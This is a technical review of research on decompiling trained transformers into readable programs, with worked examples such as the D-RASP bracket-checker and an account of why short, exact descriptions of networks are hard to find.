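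These results are for sequences of 10 numbers and networks with one or two layers, and Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express. The designer also has to make good guesses about the solution. For example, in a small network, MLPs with two inputs failed to learn the XOR of three bits, but MLPs with three inputs succeeded. Because the formulas are fitted to examples, a close match on those examples does not guarantee a match on every input. A Transformer Program does have that guarantee once its choices are sharp, because its Python is a direct translation.

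### Training with most weights set to zero

A milder restriction keeps the ordinary transformer design but allows only a few connections. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

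Such a model doesn't read back as code, but it should be easier to analyze because each neuron has few connections. Gao and colleagues tested this on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average activity. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

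The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. An early MLP layer produces two signals at the opening quotation mark. One indicates that there is a quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The description correctly predicted an error on inputs unlike those used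 to find the circuit, which is good evidence that it is faithful.

Gao and colleagues fully worked through only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. A circuit also describes only one behaviour. For example, the main parts of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and closing strings uses only nine of them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a 2026 follow-up, looks at single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

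A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability, both to train and to run. For a fixed total size, making the model sparser makes its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights gives simpler circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the leading models.

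They therefore also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned translations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, it became much more likely to output the other mark. This was a preliminary test on a four-layer model.

### Writing trained numbers back into the source

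A programmer can write a program instead of discovering it through training, then train its numbers and put the new values back into the text. *Sutra* (Leonhart, 2026) describes a programming language that allows this. A Sutra program compiles to a network of operations on arrays of numbers. True is 1, false is −1 and unknown is 0. Logical operations become smooth formulas, so gradients can pass through the whole program. For example, the XOR of a and b is −ab.

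Leonhart wrote rules for sorting inputs into five classes, compiled them into a network, and trained it. Accuracy rose from 18.7%, about what guessing would achieve, to 100% in all three runs. Training changed the vectors that the rules compare with the input, but not the rules. In a second version, training also adjusted a number that controls how strongly similarity counts. Leonhart wrote the trained value into the source code and recompiled it, and the new network's scores matched the trained network's to within about 0.0000002.

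Sutra is one developer's proof of concept, and its round trip covers one number in a program whose structure a person had already written. Most of what the network learned is in the vectors, which the source code doesn't explain.

### Is the printed code readable?

The program for finding the number after a letter is easy to follow, but most printed programs are much longer. The best Transformer Program for reversing a sequence has 1,893 lines, or 713 after automatic removal of unnecessary code. Lai-Dang and colleagues counted 5,520 lines in the original method's program for classifying questions by topic and 827 in theirs.

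The style of the code also makes it hard to understand. One head in a sorting program looks for a 1 from positions near the start of the sequence and for a 4 from later positions. Finding a 1 makes the program more likely to output 1 in the first two places. Many such rules of thumb add up to a nearly perfect sorter, but a programmer would not recognise any of them as a step in a sorting algorithm. Friedman and colleagues acknowledged in their conference slides that "computer code can still be difficult to understand", and recommended standard debugging tools.

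Reading the code can still reveal faults that testing misses. Lee and colleagues examined a program that counts how often each token occurs and had made no errors on its test set. Given seven 4s, it answered 6. The code showed that the program had counted to seven correctly, but its final layer had no label for 7 because no training example included a count of 7. Only one in 46,656 seven-token inputs drawn from six symbols requires that label. The researchers then added examples with larger counts and retrained five networks, all of which answered correctly on all 335,922 possible inputs.

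Lee and colleagues had less success with frequency ranking. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the program should list the tokens from most to least common, as 4, 3, 1, but it answered 4, 4, 1. They traced the error to the final layer. For second place, the correct token, 3, scored 15.894 and 4 scored 15.797 before one particular count of the 4s was included. That count was correct, but its weights lowered the score for 3 by 8.584 and the score for 4 by only 1.445. A retrained program answered 4, 1, 1, again because of a correct count with unhelpful weights. Each program has over 2,000 lines and 96 heads and MLPs, and Lee and colleagues could explain individual errors but not the method as a whole.

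A computer can check an exact program even if no person understands it. Lee and colleagues used a solver, which searches for inputs that break a stated rule. For the program that counts equally common tokens, the solver took about 100 minutes to check inputs of length seven and hadn't finished length eight after eight hours. They instead ran the program on every input of length eight, which is practical only because the inputs are so short.

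## Can an ordinary trained network be decompiled?

Researchers have recovered short programs from networks trained without special restrictions, but only from small networks that each do one simple task. The first successes were with recurrent networks, which read their input one token at a time and carry information from one step to the next in a single state vector.

In 2018, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who later designed RASP, extracted finite automata from recurrent networks that had learned to recognise patterns in strings. A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them as it reads each symbol. An automaton for parity, for example, needs only two states, one for an odd number of 1s so far and one for an even number, and it switches between them at every 1. The method runs the network on chosen strings and builds an automaton that gives the same answers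 on them. It then searches for a string on which the two disagree and uses it to refine the automaton. The search also found errors in networks that had made none on their test data.

MIPS, which Michaud and colleagues published in 2024, turns small recurrent networks into Python programs. It tries to rewrite the network's state as a few bits or whole numbers, tabulates how these change with each input, and searches for a formula that fits the table. In a network that adds binary numbers, for example, the state might be just the carried digit. MIPS found correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 solved 30, but failed on 13 that MIPS solved.

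Both methods depend on that single state vector, which transformers don't have.

### A decompiler trained on compiled networks

One way to decompile transformers is to train another network to do it, which requires many examples of weights paired with the right program. For *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen generated random RASP programs by repeatedly applying random operations to the variables available so far, and used Tracr to compile each program into weights. They discarded the programs that Tracr couldn't compile and the largest networks, which left around half a million pairs. Then they trained a transformer to read the weight matrices and write the program one symbol at a time.

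The decompiler reproduced about 31% of programs exactly when it was given the correct preceding code at every step, and 26% when it had to continue from its own output. In the second, more realistic setting, 73% of its programs computed the same function as the original. Many of these differed from the original only in harmless ways, such as the order of two independent lines.

This success might not carry over to trained networks. Tracr writes the same kind of operation into the weights in much the same way every time, so a decompiler can learn patterns that ordinary training doesn't produce. There is also no obvious way to build a better set of examples, because nobody knows the right program for most trained networks. The decompiler was also roughly a thousand times larger than the networks it could decompile, a ratio that would be impractical for a large language model.

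### Rewriting a transformer as a program

Huang and colleagues use a different approach that needs no examples. They use algebra to rewrite a trained transformer as an exact but very long program, then remove as much of the program as they can.

The program is written in D-RASP, short for "Decompiled RASP". In ordinary RASP, `select` gives a yes or no for each pair of positions. Attention in trained heads is rarely all-or-nothing, so in D-RASP `select` gives each pair a score. `aggregate` then adds up the scores from one or more selections, applies softmax and takes a weighted average. D-RASP also has a `project` operation, which turns a variable into a score for each possible next token. Elementwise operations can be any function, including an MLP copied directly from the network.

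A D-RASP program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`. At each position, `token` is a list with a 1 in the place for the current token and 0 everywhere else, and `pos` encodes the position number the same way. A transformer multiplies these lists, t and p, by weight matrices E and P and adds the results, so its residual stream starts as Et + Pp.

An attention head in the first layer scores each pair of positions by multiplying the two streams together with a matrix of its own, M, in between. If position i is looking back at position j, the score is

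(Etᵢ + Ppᵢ)ᵀ M (Etⱼ + Ppⱼ)

Multiplying this out gives four terms:

tᵢᵀ(EᵀME)tⱼ + tᵢᵀ(EᵀMP)pⱼ + pᵢᵀ(PᵀME)tⱼ + pᵢᵀ(PᵀMP)pⱼ

Each term becomes one `select` in the program. The useful part is the matrix in the middle, EᵀME, which has one row and one column for each token. Since t contains a single 1, the first term looks up one entry of this matrix, which measures how strongly one token attends to another. If the tokens are the 26 letters of the alphabet, the matrix is 26 × 26 however many dimensions the residual stream has. Each entry is labelled by a pair of tokens, unlike the weights in M, which have no labels.

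The head then averages t and p over the positions it attends to. The average of t is the share of attention each token received, so it has labels too. These two averages become new variables, which the next layer treats the way the first layer treated `token` and `pos`. The MLP becomes an elementwise operation that takes all the variables so far. A transformer with one layer and one head becomes a 13-line program: four `select`, two `aggregate`, one elementwise operation, five `project` and a final line that adds up the scores.

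Layer normalisation is the one obstacle to this algebra. Transformers of this kind apply it before each step, dividing a vector by a measure of its own spread. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so the terms can't be separated, and Huang and colleagues replace the divisor with a constant. They proved that the program computes exactly what the network computes if this replacement changes nothing. In practice it usually changes the outputs slightly, and for some networks it ruins them. They cite Baroni and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned language models as large as GPT-2 XL to work without the varying divisor, with little loss in performance.

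### Why the exact program is so long

The program has a separate variable for each thing that earlier layers have added to the residual stream. Every head creates a new average of every existing variable. With four heads, n variables become 5n. Huang and colleagues also try to split each MLP into separate functions of one variable each, which doubles the number again, so each layer multiplies the variables by ten. The number of `select` lines grows even faster, because each head compares every variable with every other. Their formula for the program's length gives these totals for a transformer with four heads per layer:

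| Layers | Variables | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 56 |
| 2 | 200 | 2,016 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 165,616 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 16,201,616 |

A four-layer network with 256 dimensions has only about 3 million weights in its layers, so the exact program has several times as many lines as the network has weights. The program describes the network faithfully and its tables are labelled, but it is too long to be useful until someone shortens it.

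### Pruning the program

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues look for parts that make no difference to the output. They put a gate on each connection between parts. An open gate passes on the real value, and a closed one replaces it with a constant that carries no information about the input. They train the gates and constants together to keep the predictions close to the original network's, with a penalty on the number of open gates so that as many as possible close.

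The method prunes the program in three rounds, without ever writing out all 16 million lines. In the first round, the gates are on connections between whole heads and MLPs, so closing one gate can remove thousands of lines. The second round unfolds what is left into separate paths through the network and prunes those. The third prunes individual `select` operations. Repeating the process with different penalties gives a range of programs, from long and accurate to short and less accurate.

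Huang and colleagues judge each program by how often it matches the network. A program matches on an input only if it makes the same prediction as the network at every position that counts towards the task, so one different token in a long answer makes the whole answer a mismatch. They call a decompilation successful if at least one program matches on 90% of inputs, a threshold they chose by "common sense", and they keep the shortest such program.

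The surviving program still contains tables of numbers and trained MLPs. The last step is to replace these, where possible, with operations from a small library. The library includes "the same token", "the position just before" and "every third position" for tables, and functions such as "keep only the largest entry" for MLPs. A replacement stays if the program still matches the network well enough. Huang and colleagues retrain the remaining tables on the task, with a penalty that pushes the entries towards zero and then towards whole numbers. This makes the tables easier to read, but their numbers no longer exactly match those of the original network.

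### A recovered program, line by line

One of the networks learned to check nested brackets up to four deep. After each symbol, it has to say which symbols may come next: an opening bracket, a closing bracket or the end of the string. The network has one layer, two heads and 256 dimensions. Huang and colleagues recovered this program from it:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
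logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The first line averages `token` over all positions so far. The empty brackets mean there are no selections, so all positions count equally, and `a1` holds the share of each symbol. The second line turns these shares into a score for each possible next symbol. The third passes the scores on unchanged, and the fourth allows every symbol with a positive score.

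The rule in the second line has three parts. It allows the end of the string if the two kinds of bracket have equal shares, and a closing bracket if opening brackets have the larger share. It allows an opening bracket if the difference between the shares is less than four times the share of the start marker. The last condition works because every string has exactly one start marker, so dividing the difference by the marker's share gives the current depth. For the string "(())", the steps are:

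| Read so far | Start marker | Opening | Closing | Depth | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | opening, end |
| ( | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | opening, closing |
| (( | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2 | opening, closing |
| (() | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | opening, closing |
| (()) | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0 | opening, end |

The program matched the network on 99% of inputs. It also shows that the network works with shares instead of a counter, which test scores don't reveal. The difference that one bracket makes to those shares shrinks as the string gets longer, so the network will probably start to make mistakes on strings much longer than those in the tests.

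However, the second line is still the trained MLP, because nothing in the library matched it. The researchers worked out the three-part rule by looking at the MLP's outputs on sample inputs.

### What the method recovered

Huang and colleagues trained networks on 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. The networks had one, two or four layers and one, two or four heads, with 16, 64 or 256 dimensions. The researchers trained them on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they kept the network that did best on the longer inputs, and sometimes others for comparison.

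On eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, at least one network worked on the longer inputs, and the method recovered a program for all eight. It failed on the other three, which were parity, binary addition and copying strings with many repeated symbols. Among the formal languages, the method succeeded on nine of the 14 networks that worked on longer inputs and failed on the three that did not work on them. Three of the nine successes are easy cases in which the program has no attention, because the current symbol determines what can come next or the answer is always the same.

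The table shows some of the recovered programs, with match rates after the final step.

| Task | Layers | Heads per layer | Lines | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the most common letter | 4 | 4 | 3 | 100% |
| Find the majority in three interleaved strings | 4 | 1 | 7 | 97% |
| Count from one number to another | 1 | 4 | 10 | 92% |
| Sort numbers | 1 | 1 | 5 | 90% |
| Copy a string in which no pair of neighbours repeats | 2 | 4 | 9 | 91% |
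| Reverse a string with no repeats | 4 | 1 | 9 | 98% |
| Check brackets up to 4 deep | 1 | 2 | 4 | 99% |
| Check brackets up to 12 deep | 4 | 2 | 14 | 99% |

The program for finding the most common letter averages `token` and picks the letter with the largest share. It came from a network whose exact translation has 16,201,616 lines, and a one-layer network with a 56-line translation gave the same program. This is a good sign, because the larger network's extra layers and heads did not appear in the program.

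The sorting program uses a single attention head. At each number, the head attends most strongly to slightly larger numbers, and the MLP picks out the strongest. Given 10, 15, 4 and 9, the head starts from the smallest number, 4, then finds 9, 10 and 15 in turn. No number in the list is larger than 15, so the attention spreads out over many tokens, and the MLP responds to this spread by ending the list. The RASP sorting program in the Tracr tests instead counts how many numbers are smaller than each one.

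The program for copying strings without repeated tokens uses the same two-step pattern that Friedman and colleagues found in a restricted network, but here the method recovered the pattern automatically from an ordinary network.

Two networks could do the same task in different ways, and so could one network at different points in training. Huang and colleagues took a network that copies strings with no repeated pairs and decompiled it twice, after 3,300 training steps and at the end of training. The earlier program compares the current token and the previous token in two separate selections and adds the scores. In the later program, an MLP first merges three neighbouring tokens into one variable, and a single selection compares these merged variables. Both versions copied long strings almost perfectly, so the network's accuracy would not have shown the change.

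The programs are fairly stable when the researchers repeat only the pruning. For 10 of 21 networks, all successful pruning runs gave the same program. For 17 of the 21, the other runs gave programs that differed from the chosen one only by added or removed parts.

### Networks that fail on longer inputs

If a network has learned a general method, it should work on inputs longer than those it trained on, and a short program should be able to describe it. Theorists have conjectured that these two properties go together. In *Decompiling Transformers*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues state flatly that networks that fail on longer inputs can't be decompiled. Their decompilation method worked on every network in their main algorithmic set that had at least 90% accuracy on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens, and on no others in that set.

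It also held within a single training run of a network that copies strings without repeats. After 1,400 steps, the network got 99.9% right at the lengths it trained on but 81% right at the longest lengths, and the method failed. The method worked on the finished network, which got about 99% right at the longest lengths.

A larger test gave messier results. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks for each of the eight tasks, changing only the random starting point.

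| Task | Decompiled, of 10 | Worked on longer inputs, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the most common letter | 10 | 10 |
| Find the more common bit | 10 | 10 |
| Sort | 10 | 10 |
| Copy, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 |
| Copy, no repeated pairs | 7 | 10 |
| Reverse | 9 | 8 |
| Majority in three interleaved strings | 2 | 0 |
| Count | 1 | 1 |

In total, 56 of the 80 networks could be decompiled and 56 worked on longer inputs, but they were not the same 56. At least three networks could be decompiled into a short program but didn't reach 90% on longer inputs, though they may have come close, and at least three others reached 90% but couldn't be decompiled. The two results are still strongly linked. The table also shows how much depends on luck. Counting is among the successes above, but only one of ten counting networks could be decompiled.

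The programs had to match the networks on inputs of up to 150 tokens. A network that fails on long inputs may behave erratically there, so the test could miss a simple method that it uses on short ones. Huang and colleagues checked this with six networks that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens and poor beyond that. When they required a match only up to 50 tokens, three of the six could be decompiled. In the other three, replacing the varying divisor in layer normalisation still destroyed almost all agreement with the original network. So some networks perform almost perfectly on everything they trained on, yet this method cannot find a short program for them.

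The programs recovered in the three successful cases don't explain why those networks fail on longer inputs, because the programs stop matching the networks at exactly the lengths where the failures happen. This is apparently because layer normalisation starts to matter at those lengths.

### When no short program turns up

A network may have a short program even if the search fails to find one. The network that checks brackets up to three deep was perfect at every length tested, and the method found similar programs for depths 2, 4 and 12, but it failed at depth 3 because it could not replace the divisor with a constant. The same problem caused the other four failures among networks that had mastered their formal language. For one of those four, there is also a theoretical reason to expect failure, since the language can't be expressed in C-RASP, a dialect of RASP that theorists use to study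 which tasks transformers can generalise on.

Huang and colleagues tried pruning the networks that had failed while leaving layer normalisation alone, but most still needed a large share of their connections to match their original behaviour. For such a network, the user gets a tangled diagram of connected parts or the original weights, because the method doesn't produce a partly readable program with the unexplained remainder marked off.

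Even the successful programs require a lot of human interpretation. The library replaced 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLPs. The rest are tables and trained functions, which the researchers interpreted by looking at heat maps and sample outputs. Counting lines therefore understates the programs' size. The sorting program has five lines, but one of them contains a table with about 150 rows and 150 columns, or about 22,500 numbers. The table's pattern is simple enough to describe in one sentence, but that description is less exact than the table.

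The final replacements can also make a program less faithful. One program for the interleaved strings matched its network on 92% of inputs before this step and 80% after it, and a counting program fell from 94% to 86%. Both ended up below the threshold for success. The average match across all the networks was 95% on random inputs. This is enough to identify the main method a network uses, but the remaining 5% could include rare inputs on which the network does something quite different.

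A D-RASP program covers inputs of any length the network accepts, because one `select` stands for all the connections that follow the same rule, whereas a circuit usually applies to inputs of one form and length. But the method works only on transformers that, like GPT-2, learn a separate vector for each position, and most current language models handle positions differently.

The larger difficulty is that a language model has learned a huge number of tasks at once. In their conference slides, Huang and colleagues say that a whole language model probably has no short RASP program, though it may contain short subprograms for particular tasks. Researchers have found the two-step copying pattern in real language models, which is some evidence that such subprograms exist. Huang and colleagues have not tried to extract one, which would require separating it from everything else the same heads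 and MLPs do. This problem did not come up in networks with only one task.

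## Why are short, exact descriptions of trained networks hard to find?

Every trained network has an exact description, its list of weights. The difficulty is finding a much shorter one. Huang and colleagues recovered a three-line program from a four-layer network, but that network did a single simple task. An exact description of a language model must include the facts the model has memorised, which sets a minimum length. Other obstacles make a short description hard to find, check or keep exact, but they don't prove that none exists.

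### Stored facts

Suppose a network has memorised the answers to a million unrelated questions, each with 1,024 possible answers. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, there are 2^10,000,000 possible sets of answers. There are slightly fewer bit strings shorter than 10 million bits, so no notation can give every set its own description that short. A notation can shorten the descriptions of some sets, but it can save more than 20 bits on fewer than one set in a million.

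This limit is absolute if the answers are unrelated. But most real facts are partly predictable. For example, someone who knows where a person grew up can usually guess that person's native language, so a description can state the rule and list the exceptions. The limit is also small compared with the size of a language model. Ten million bits is 1.25 megabytes, while 8 billion weights at 16 bits each take up 16 gigabytes.

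The procedure that uses the facts can still be short. "Find the row for this question and return the answer" works for a table of ten rows or a million. A description could therefore consist of a table and a procedure for searching it, and people would mostly need to read the procedure. Kim's language model, with its large tables of text statistics, comes close to this design. But a reader who skipped the table could miss something important, such as a secret trigger phrase in a single row.

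Ordinary training doesn't separate facts from procedures in this way. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched off neurons in language models to see how the models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when the text concerns either John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, or the Gospel writer. Deleting a single row wouldn't remove either fact, but the way the model stores them is still partly interpretable.

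An exact description must also include the network's mistakes. "Gives the capital of each country" is enough for a network that makes no mistakes. If the network gets 12 capitals wrong, the description needs 12 exceptions, each with the wrong answer. Many such errors probably depend on accidents, such as the random starting weights, and follow no rule that would shorten the list.

### Lists of cases

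A ReLU neuron is on when its total input is positive and off otherwise. In a network of ordinary ReLU layers, the output is a linear formula in the input once we know which neurons are on. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) is 0 when x is below 0, x when x is between 0 and 1, and 2x − 1 when x is above 1. A list of such cases describes the network exactly, and each case is easy to reason about.

The list can be extremely long. With 32 neurons there are up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations of on and off. The number of inputs limits how many can occur. A single layer of 32 neurons has at most 33 cases with one input and at most 529 with two, and it needs 32 inputs to reach all 4.3 billion. Deeper networks can have billions of cases with only one input. For example, the function 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Each time the function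 is applied to its own output, the number of straight pieces doubles, so 32 layers with two neurons each produce 2³² pieces.

This doesn't rule out a short description in another form. The sum ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + … + ReLU(x₃₂) has all 4.3 billion cases, and "add up the positive inputs" describes it exactly. That description is short because the cases follow a pattern. A trained network's cases may also follow a pattern, but nobody could read enough of the list to find it. Most current language models use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so they don't have exact linear cases.

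### Features in overlapping directions

Superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, causes a different problem. For example, a layer with two dimensions might store three features in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are evenly spaced around a circle. The layer's vector is the sum of the directions of the active features. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each number in the vector by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the products. Each reading should be 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not.

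| Active features | Vector | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, a ReLU turns the negative readings into 0 and the result is exactly right. When two are active, each appears at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 0.03% of inputs. The network can therefore represent a third feature with only rare errors.

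Superposition still allows a short approximate description of a layer, but it makes an exact one long unless the features' directions follow some pattern. For example, "This layer stores three features" is short and nearly always right, but an exact description must also specify what happens when the features interfere. Listing every feature's direction would do this, but a million features in 4,096 dimensions would take about 4 billion numbers, as many as a medium-sized language model has weights. Superposition also makes the features hard to find, since they no longer match individual neurons.

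Researchers have mostly looked for short, exact descriptions of trained networks with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. This loses information. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that replacing the activity at one layer of a language model with the output of the best sparse autoencoders of the time usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda replied that lost accuracy is hard to convert reliably into computing power. A full description would need to replace many layers at once, which could make the losses worse.

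In 2026 several researchers argued that networks are much less tangled than this work assumed. One of them, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped make the original case for superposition. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found an image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and they concluded that the model was storing it there for later layers to recover. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons. Almost no neurons in the model's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the model's size and training data unchanged.

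Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started with one job and expanded from it. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) have one main job. Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis, and The Information called the research controversial.

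Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity on each input raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. That model could also imitate the neuron's strong responses well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

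These results are good evidence that many neurons can be interpreted directly, but they are far from exact. The 95% figure comes from comparisons with random text, which is probably an easy test, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions. Describing each neuron briefly also doesn't produce a short description of the network. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or about 460,000 in all. At ten words each, their descriptions would total about 4.6 million words and would omit how the neurons affect one another.

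### Many partial rules

Even if we can tell what every neuron does, the neurons together may not form a recognisable algorithm. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) investigated how language models solve problems such as "226 − 68 =". They tested four models, including Llama3-8B, on problems with two numbers and one of the four basic operations. For Llama3-8B, the numbers and answers ranged from 0 to 1,000, because the model represents each number in that range as a single token.

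Nikankin and colleagues found the circuit by swapping in activity from a different problem, one part of the model at a time, and measuring how much the answer changed. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the final position, where MLP layers in the second half of the network then build up the answer. When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activity, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. In each of those later MLP layers, 200 neurons (about 1.5%) were enough.

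Most of these neurons follow simple rules of thumb. One responds to subtraction problems whose answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of just one of the two numbers, and often pass that information on to later layers without raising the scores of particular answers.

Weak rules can combine into an exact answer. Suppose one neuron adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number ending in 8, and a third to every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. For 226 − 68, the scores of four candidates would be:

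| Candidate | From 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 188 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

No single rule picks out 158, but it gets the highest total score when the rules' contributions are added together. Real models use far more rules than this example. For each operation, Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons to some type of heuristic. Their criterion was fairly loose, requiring only a 60% overlap between the problems that activated the neuron and those that fitted the heuristic. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, so an account of subtraction leaves much of multiplication unexplained.

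The researchers also checked earlier stages of training to see whether the models had first learned a proper algorithm and then replaced it. They found that the same kind of mechanism was present from early on and gradually approached its final form.

"It subtracts" is a short description of the model's answers on problems it gets right, but it doesn't match the model's computation and can't be used to predict where the model will fail. A faithful description seems to need thousands of rules and their strengths. Friedman and colleagues had the same trouble with their sorting program.

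A long list of rules may still have a short summary that nobody has noticed. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that language models, including some of those that Nikankin and colleagues studied, represent numbers partly as angles. If a full turn corresponds to 10, then 7 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°. Their sum is 432°, which is one full turn plus 72°, the angle for 2, so the last digit of 7 + 5 is 2. Angles for which a full turn corresponds to other numbers give the rest of the answer. On this account, a neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 could be one piece of a rotation, and a single formula might replace many separate rules. Neither the list of rules nor the account based on angles reproduces the models' arithmetic exactly. Partial rules therefore make a short description harder to find, and the existing evidence doesn't show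 how short it could be.

### Several descriptions that pass the same tests

Researchers can also find too many short descriptions. Suppose a network contains two identical neurons, u and v, that both compute A AND B, and it outputs 1 if either of them is on. If either neuron is switched off, the other still produces every output correctly. The descriptions "the network uses u" and "the network uses v" therefore both pass this test, but each leaves out the other neuron. A researcher who only tried switching off u might conclude that it does nothing, because the output wouldn't change.

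Two people can also agree on the circuit and disagree about what it does. In the XOR network from the first section, h₁ is the OR neuron, h₂ is the AND neuron, and the third neuron outputs 1 when h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 is above zero. One reader might describe the third neuron as "h₁ and not h₂" and another as "h₁ differs from h₂". Both descriptions are correct on all four inputs, because h₂ is never on when h₁ is off. They give different outputs only if someone forces h₁ to 0 and h₂ to 1. The total is then −1.5, so the neuron outputs 0, but under the second description it would output 1.

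Méloux and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that several incompatible explanations of the same network can pass interpretability researchers' tests. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls this the Rashomon effect and describes it as perhaps the greatest challenge in finding circuits, because the result can depend on how the researcher does the analysis. Researchers often start by specifying an algorithm to look for, and they will then generally miss any algorithm they didn't think to specify.

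This means that a network may have several short descriptions, which makes each one harder to trust. If two descriptions agree on every input and every edit that anyone will ever try, choosing the wrong one does no harm. But it could mislead people who rely on it in situations that their tests didn't cover. More demanding tests can eliminate some candidates, as forcing h₁ and h₂ into an unusual state does here. Causal abstraction is a theory of what such tests should require.

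### Searching for the smallest circuit

A network with 1,000 parts has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible circuits, or about 10³⁰¹, so nobody can try them all to find the smallest one that does a task. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that many versions of this problem are intractable for MLPs, meaning that no algorithm can solve every instance in a reasonable time, given standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP. Many versions remain intractable even when an approximate answer would do.

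The logic gates from the first section show why short, exact descriptions are hard to find. Any logical formula, such as (A OR B) AND NOT C, can be compiled into a network. The smallest circuit in that network is the smallest set of neurons that gives the same output on every input with all the other neurons switched off. If no input makes the formula true, the network always outputs 0, so a circuit with no neurons is enough. Otherwise, the circuit needs at least one neuron. A method that always found the smallest circuit would therefore determine whether any given formula can be true. Deciding this is the satisfiability problem, and no known algorithm can solve all large instances of it in a practical amount of time.

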